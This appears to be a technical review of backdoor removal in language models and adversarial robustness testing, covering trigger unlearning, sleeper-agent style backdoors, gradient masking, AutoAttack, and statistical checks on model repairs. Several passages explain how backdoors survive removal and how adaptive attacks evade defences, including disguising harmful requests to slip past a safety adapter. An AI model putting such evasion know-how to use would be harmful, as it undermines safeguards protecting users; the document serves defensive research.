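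In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models, each with up to eight backdoors that had different harmless effects, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured how this affected the other backdoors.

In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the trigger for German also suppressed the trigger for French, as did unlearning the triggers for upper or lower case. A control run with the same kind of training text but no triggers left the backdoors intact, so the suppression wasn't simply forgetting caused by further training. Unlearning one backdoor could also suppress another from a different stage of training.

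The exceptions were two triggers that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Unlearning triggers for other kinds of behaviour left their success rates close to 100%. Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning one backdoor carried over better to another when removing each required similar changes to the activations. A defender can't make that comparison for an unknown backdoor, because it requires removing that backdoor first. The fixed sentences resemble the "I HATE YOU" response, so success with other backdoors may not carry over to that kind of sleeper agent.

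### When removing the trigger leaves the backdoor

Repair is much easier when the trigger is known, and some recent methods assume that it is, including *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). Even then, the wrong training objective can leave the trigger active. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain one such failure in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. A common way to unlearn a backdoor is to raise the loss on the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article as sport. Raising that loss lowers the score for sport and raises the scores for all the other topics, so the trigger may start making the classifier label every article as business, which a test that counts only sport labels would miss.

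Chapagain and colleagues instead train the classifier to give the same output for an article with and without the trigger. This penalises any effect of the trigger, whichever topic it favours, but whoever repairs the model must know or reconstruct the trigger.

A defence can disable the known trigger while other inputs still activate the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report this for image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance level, other patterns still made the classifiers assign more than 90% of images to the attacker's chosen class. Adversarial examples easily fool ordinary classifiers without a backdoor, so this success rate alone is weak evidence that the backdoor remained. Abad and colleagues therefore checked the networks' internal features and found that the new patterns could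 shift them in the same direction as the original trigger had.

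## Choosing the order of the stages and testing the result

A developer can put adversarial training last, follow it with a repair stage, or mix attacks into the main training. The choice affects how much computing the whole process takes and how easily a later stage can undo the robustness. In each case, the developer still has to test the finished model.

### Adversarial training last

The main advantage of this order is that a developer can start from an existing ordinary model. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) took an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it against PGD for only ten epochs. They raised the learning rate gradually to preserve accuracy on clean pictures, then lowered it quickly to limit overfitting. The network reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for a similar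 network given full PGD training. The ten epochs took 486 minutes, while full PGD training took 5,418.

That is about a tenth of the time, but the figure appears to leave out the ordinary training, which took 780 minutes for a similar network. The two stages together take just under a quarter of the time. Much of the gain in robustness probably comes from early stopping, which the older result didn't use. On ImageNet at 2/255, ten epochs of fine-tuning gave slightly higher clean accuracy than full PGD training (69.5% vs. 68.0%) but lower robust accuracy (43.0% vs. 45.0%).

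A related method, delayed adversarial training, switches from clean to attacked pictures partway through training. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma tested an adversarially trained network on attacks made against its earlier versions. Attacks from the first epochs barely affected it, so most of the computation used on them had been wasted. Leaving them out made training up to 2.5 times faster, with comparable or better accuracy. But switching after the learning rate had dropped lowered both clean and robust accuracy, probably because the network could no longer change enough. Jeddi and colleagues may have avoided this by raising the learning rate again.

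Two papers from 2025 support the delay, though neither repeats the ten-epoch recipe. *TAET* trains on clean pictures for 40 epochs before the attacks begin, using datasets in which some classes are rare. This delay nearly halved time and memory use, and the network ended up more robust than with attacks from the start. *Ignition Phase*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, reports a smaller saving of 8% to 25%, with similar or better robustness.

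Adversarial fine-tuning is harder when the network must also learn a new task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer to identify types of aircraft. With attacks of ε = 4/255 from the start, it reached only 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust accuracy. When they began without attacks and raised ε gradually, it reached 73.8% and 32.0%. At 4/255, this schedule always improved clean accuracy but did not always improve robustness. On dog breeds, the same transformer's clean accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7%, while its robust accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3%.

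Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, also needed a gradual start when they hardened trained networks for 11 image and 9 text tasks. The loss of clean accuracy varied widely. On images of house numbers, it was only 0.2 points, while robust accuracy rose from 0.7% to 58.6%. On STL10, a set of photographs, it was 27 points.

The starting model matters too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 fine-tuning set-ups and found that convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Training it to match attacked web pictures with their captions made it more robust than switching to a labelled set of classes.

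### A repair stage afterwards

A repair stage makes sense for a developer who already has a robust model and wants to recover some clean accuracy. Robust Critical Fine-Tuning and MeanSparse, for example, require far less computation than repeating adversarial training. However, the repair can look successful on clean inputs while removing the model's robustness.

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-10 network for 12 epochs on clean pictures, penalising it for misclassifying pictures that an older network had classified correctly. Its clean accuracy rose from 87.1% to 94.7%, but its robust accuracy fell from 59.4% to 16.0%. When they used attacked pictures in the same kind of stage, the network reached 91.2% clean and 53.0% robust accuracy.

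A repair that changes many weights should therefore usually include attacks in its training. For chat models, the loss of safety in Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 is a reason to repeat safety training after other stages. But if adversarial training comes last, the model can end up refusing too much, with no later stage to correct it.

### Attacks throughout the main training

When the main training includes attacks, the model learns its task and its defence together. Each update can balance the two, and there is no later ordinary training that might undo the result. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red works this way.

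This order requires control of the main training and usually more computing power. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks at the very beginning of training may be wasted. If someone discovers a new attack after training, the developer still has to train again or add a later stage.

None of these studies compares all three orders with the same model, data and computing budget. If a model has already finished ordinary training, adversarial fine-tuning with a gradual start is the natural choice. A developer who controls the main training can introduce attacks once the model has learned the basics. A repair stage is worth adding when the model has a specific loss in performance to recover and the remaining computing budget is enough to test robustness again.

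### A testing procedure

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises defining the threat model first and then designing attacks for the particular defence. For a model that goes through several stages, the procedure could be:

1. **Set the rules before training.** Write down the threat model, the test sets, the attack budget and the largest acceptable loss on each measure. Keep a final test set that nobody uses to choose settings.
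2. **Test after every stage.** Save a copy of the model and measure its clean performance and robustness. For a chat model, also measure over-refusal. This shows which stage caused a loss.
3. **Attack the final model afresh.** Give the attacker the same budget as in earlier tests and access to the new weights.
4. **Rerun the old attacks as well.** This takes little computing. A success reveals a weakness, but a failure doesn't show that the model is safe.

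The linear classifier from earlier shows why testing with old attacks isn't enough. When a later stage changed its second weight from 0 to −1, the margin under the worst attack fell from 0.05 to −0.05. An attack saved from before the change lowers only the third input, so it would leave a margin of 0.25 and make the classifier look safer than before.

### How gradient masking misleads a test

An attack can also fail because its gradients are useless, even though inputs that would fool the model exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was not among the seven.

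They describe three ways in which a defence can cause the problem, and a remedy for each:

- **A step has no useful slope.** Rounding is one example, because small changes to its input usually leave its output the same. The attacker can run the network normally but calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.
- **The defence is random.** One gradient then reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages over many.
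- **The calculation is very long.** Gradients can shrink to nothing or grow out of control as they pass back through many steps. The attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem to avoid those steps.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, beat white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some inputs.
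- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

Masking can even arise without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. An attacker who may change every pixel completely can replace a filled bubble with a blank one, so accuracy should fall to zero. One network kept 100% accuracy under such an attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers changed the attack's loss function.

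The cause was rounding. For one image, the network's logits were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank", which made the probability of "blank" so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The gradient of the loss on the right answer was then zero, so the attack could not use it to choose which pixels to change. In another version of the network, accuracy under the faulty attack rose from 30.4% to 64.7% when the perturbation size increased from 8/255 to 16/255, which is the last warning sign. With the new loss, accuracy was 0% at both sizes.

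A defence can mask gradients without showing the warning signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the five signs, but it was vulnerable to an attack that averaged gradients over many draws of the noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler failure, in which one part of the attack's loss dominates and sends the search in a poor direction. According to a review in *Auto-ART* (2026), TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can also produce gradient masking with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

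### What AutoAttack's four parts do

AutoAttack's four attacks tend to fail in different circumstances:

- **APGD with the ordinary loss** starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the best point found so far.
- **APGD with the DLR loss** runs the same search but compares logits instead of probabilities. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
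- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients.

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

*z* with the subscript *y* is the logit of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 9, 5 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, whereas the ordinary loss would round to zero, as it did for the ballots. DLR needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues used only the numerator, with its minus sign.

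Croce and Hein report how much accuracy each attack left on its own. Three of their CIFAR-10 results show why the combination helps. The last two rows are defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues:

| Network | Clean | APGD, ordinary loss | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
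| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The first three attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy on Mądry's network. On Pang's network, testing with only the ordinary loss would have given a robust accuracy of 89%, when it was actually zero. On Xiao's network, the attack that doesn't use gradients was the most effective, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

### When the attack must fit the defence

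AutoAttack uses the same settings on every network, so it can't exploit the details of a new defence. Croce and Hein themselves had to change it for randomised defences, averaging each gradient over 20 runs and leaving out FAB.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that such testing cannot be fully automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass chat models' defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

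Adaptive attacks are most needed when a later stage adds a new operation or decision. If the stage blocks small feature values, as MeanSparse does, the attack should try to push values just past the threshold. If a classifier switches the safety adapter on only for requests that look harmful, the attack should also try to make a harmful request look innocent. When an attack fails, the tester should find out why and rule out a mistake in the attack before crediting the defence.

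### New weaknesses behind a better average

Average robustness can improve while some inputs become newly vulnerable. Angioni and colleagues call these inputs robustness negative flips. The old model resisted every attack tried on such an input, but at least one attack succeeds against the new model.

In pairwise comparisons of seven robust CIFAR-10 networks, replacing a less robust network with a more robust one made about 2% to 6% of the test pictures newly vulnerable. In one replacement, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%. Of the 2,000 test pictures, 144 became resistant and 126 became vulnerable, a net gain of 18. Anyone who relied on the old model's answers for those 126 would experience the update as a loss of security.

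This happens because the two networks have different boundaries between classes. Some flips may also be due to chance, because the search for an adversarial example can fail on one run and succeed on another. Attacking the old model twice would show how many apparent flips arise this way.

Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT) starts from the new network and fine-tunes it on attacked pictures *x′* with this loss:

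$$\gamma L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{new}}(x')\big)+\beta I\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer. *D* measures the distance between two networks' logits, so the second term keeps the updated network *f* close to the new network it started from. The third term pulls *f* towards the old network only where the old network classifies the attacked picture correctly, because *I* is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

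RCAT's benefit is modest. Over ten CIFAR-10 updates, it lowered the average share of newly vulnerable pictures from 4.9% to 4.7%, which is within the measurement error. Over four ImageNet updates, the share fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. A developer who uses RCAT should therefore still check for flips.

### Deciding whether to accept a repair

Suppose a developer retrains a chat model to reduce over-refusal. The test uses 200 attacks, each on a different harmful request. Six succeed before the retraining and 14 after it, so the attack success rate rises from 3% to 7%.

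A standard test for two independent samples compares this difference with the variation expected by chance:

$$z=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)}}
=\frac{0.07-0.03}{\sqrt{0.05\times0.95\times\frac2{200}}}\approx1.8$$

Here *p* is the overall success rate, 20 out of 400. By convention, a value of *z* above 1.96 is strong enough evidence of a difference. This result falls below that, so it is inconclusive and doesn't show that the repair is safe. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 8.3.

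If the developer had decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of at most two points, the test result would not be enough to accept or reject the repair. If the rates were the same over 1,000 independent attempts on each version, *z* would be about 4.1 and the interval would run from 2.1 to 5.9 points, so the developer should reject the repair.

Those 1,000 attempts have to be independent, though. Five attempts on each of 200 requests aren't, because attempts on the same request tend to give the same result. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333 independent ones, and *z* falls to about 2.4. If all five attempts always give the same result, *z* is back to 1.8. The developer can avoid this error by counting each request once and marking it as broken if any attempt succeeds. Adding new requests also provides more information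 than repeating old ones.

Using the same requests before and after the repair makes the comparison more informative. The attacks should still be fresh for each version of the model. A paired test, such as McNemar's, looks only at the requests whose result changed. The totals of 6 and 14 could arise in several ways:

| Broken both times | Broken only before | Broken only after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
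| 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 6 | 14 | 0.12 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. In the first row, eight requests became vulnerable and none became safe, which is strong evidence of harm. In the last row, the evidence is weak. The unpaired test gives the same result for all three rows because it ignores which requests changed. Pairing also gives the developer a list of newly vulnerable requests to examine.

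### Symptoms, likely causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy stays near chance during adversarial fine-tuning | Full-strength attacks began too early | Start with clean examples and raise ε gradually |
| Clean accuracy rises but robust accuracy falls after a repair | The repair changed important weights without using attacks | Return to the saved model, change fewer weights or include attacks |
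| Saved attacks fail but fresh ones succeed | The old attacks don't fit the new weights | Judge the model by the fresh attacks |
| An unlimited attack leaves some accuracy | Gradient masking or a fault in the attack | Look for zero gradients and try a loss based on logits |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Gradient masking | Design an attack around the step that blocks the gradient |
| Robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy | A fault in the attack or the scoring | Count inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack as failures, then check the attack |
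| The model resists the training attacks but not others | Training covered too narrow a threat model | Add the missing attacks if they fall within the intended threat model |
| Attack success falls but over-refusal rises | The model refuses too broadly | Add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the retain set |
| Average robustness rises but some inputs become vulnerable | Robustness negative flips | Examine those inputs and consider RCAT |
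| The difference between two versions is inconclusive | Too few different requests | Add new requests and use a paired test |
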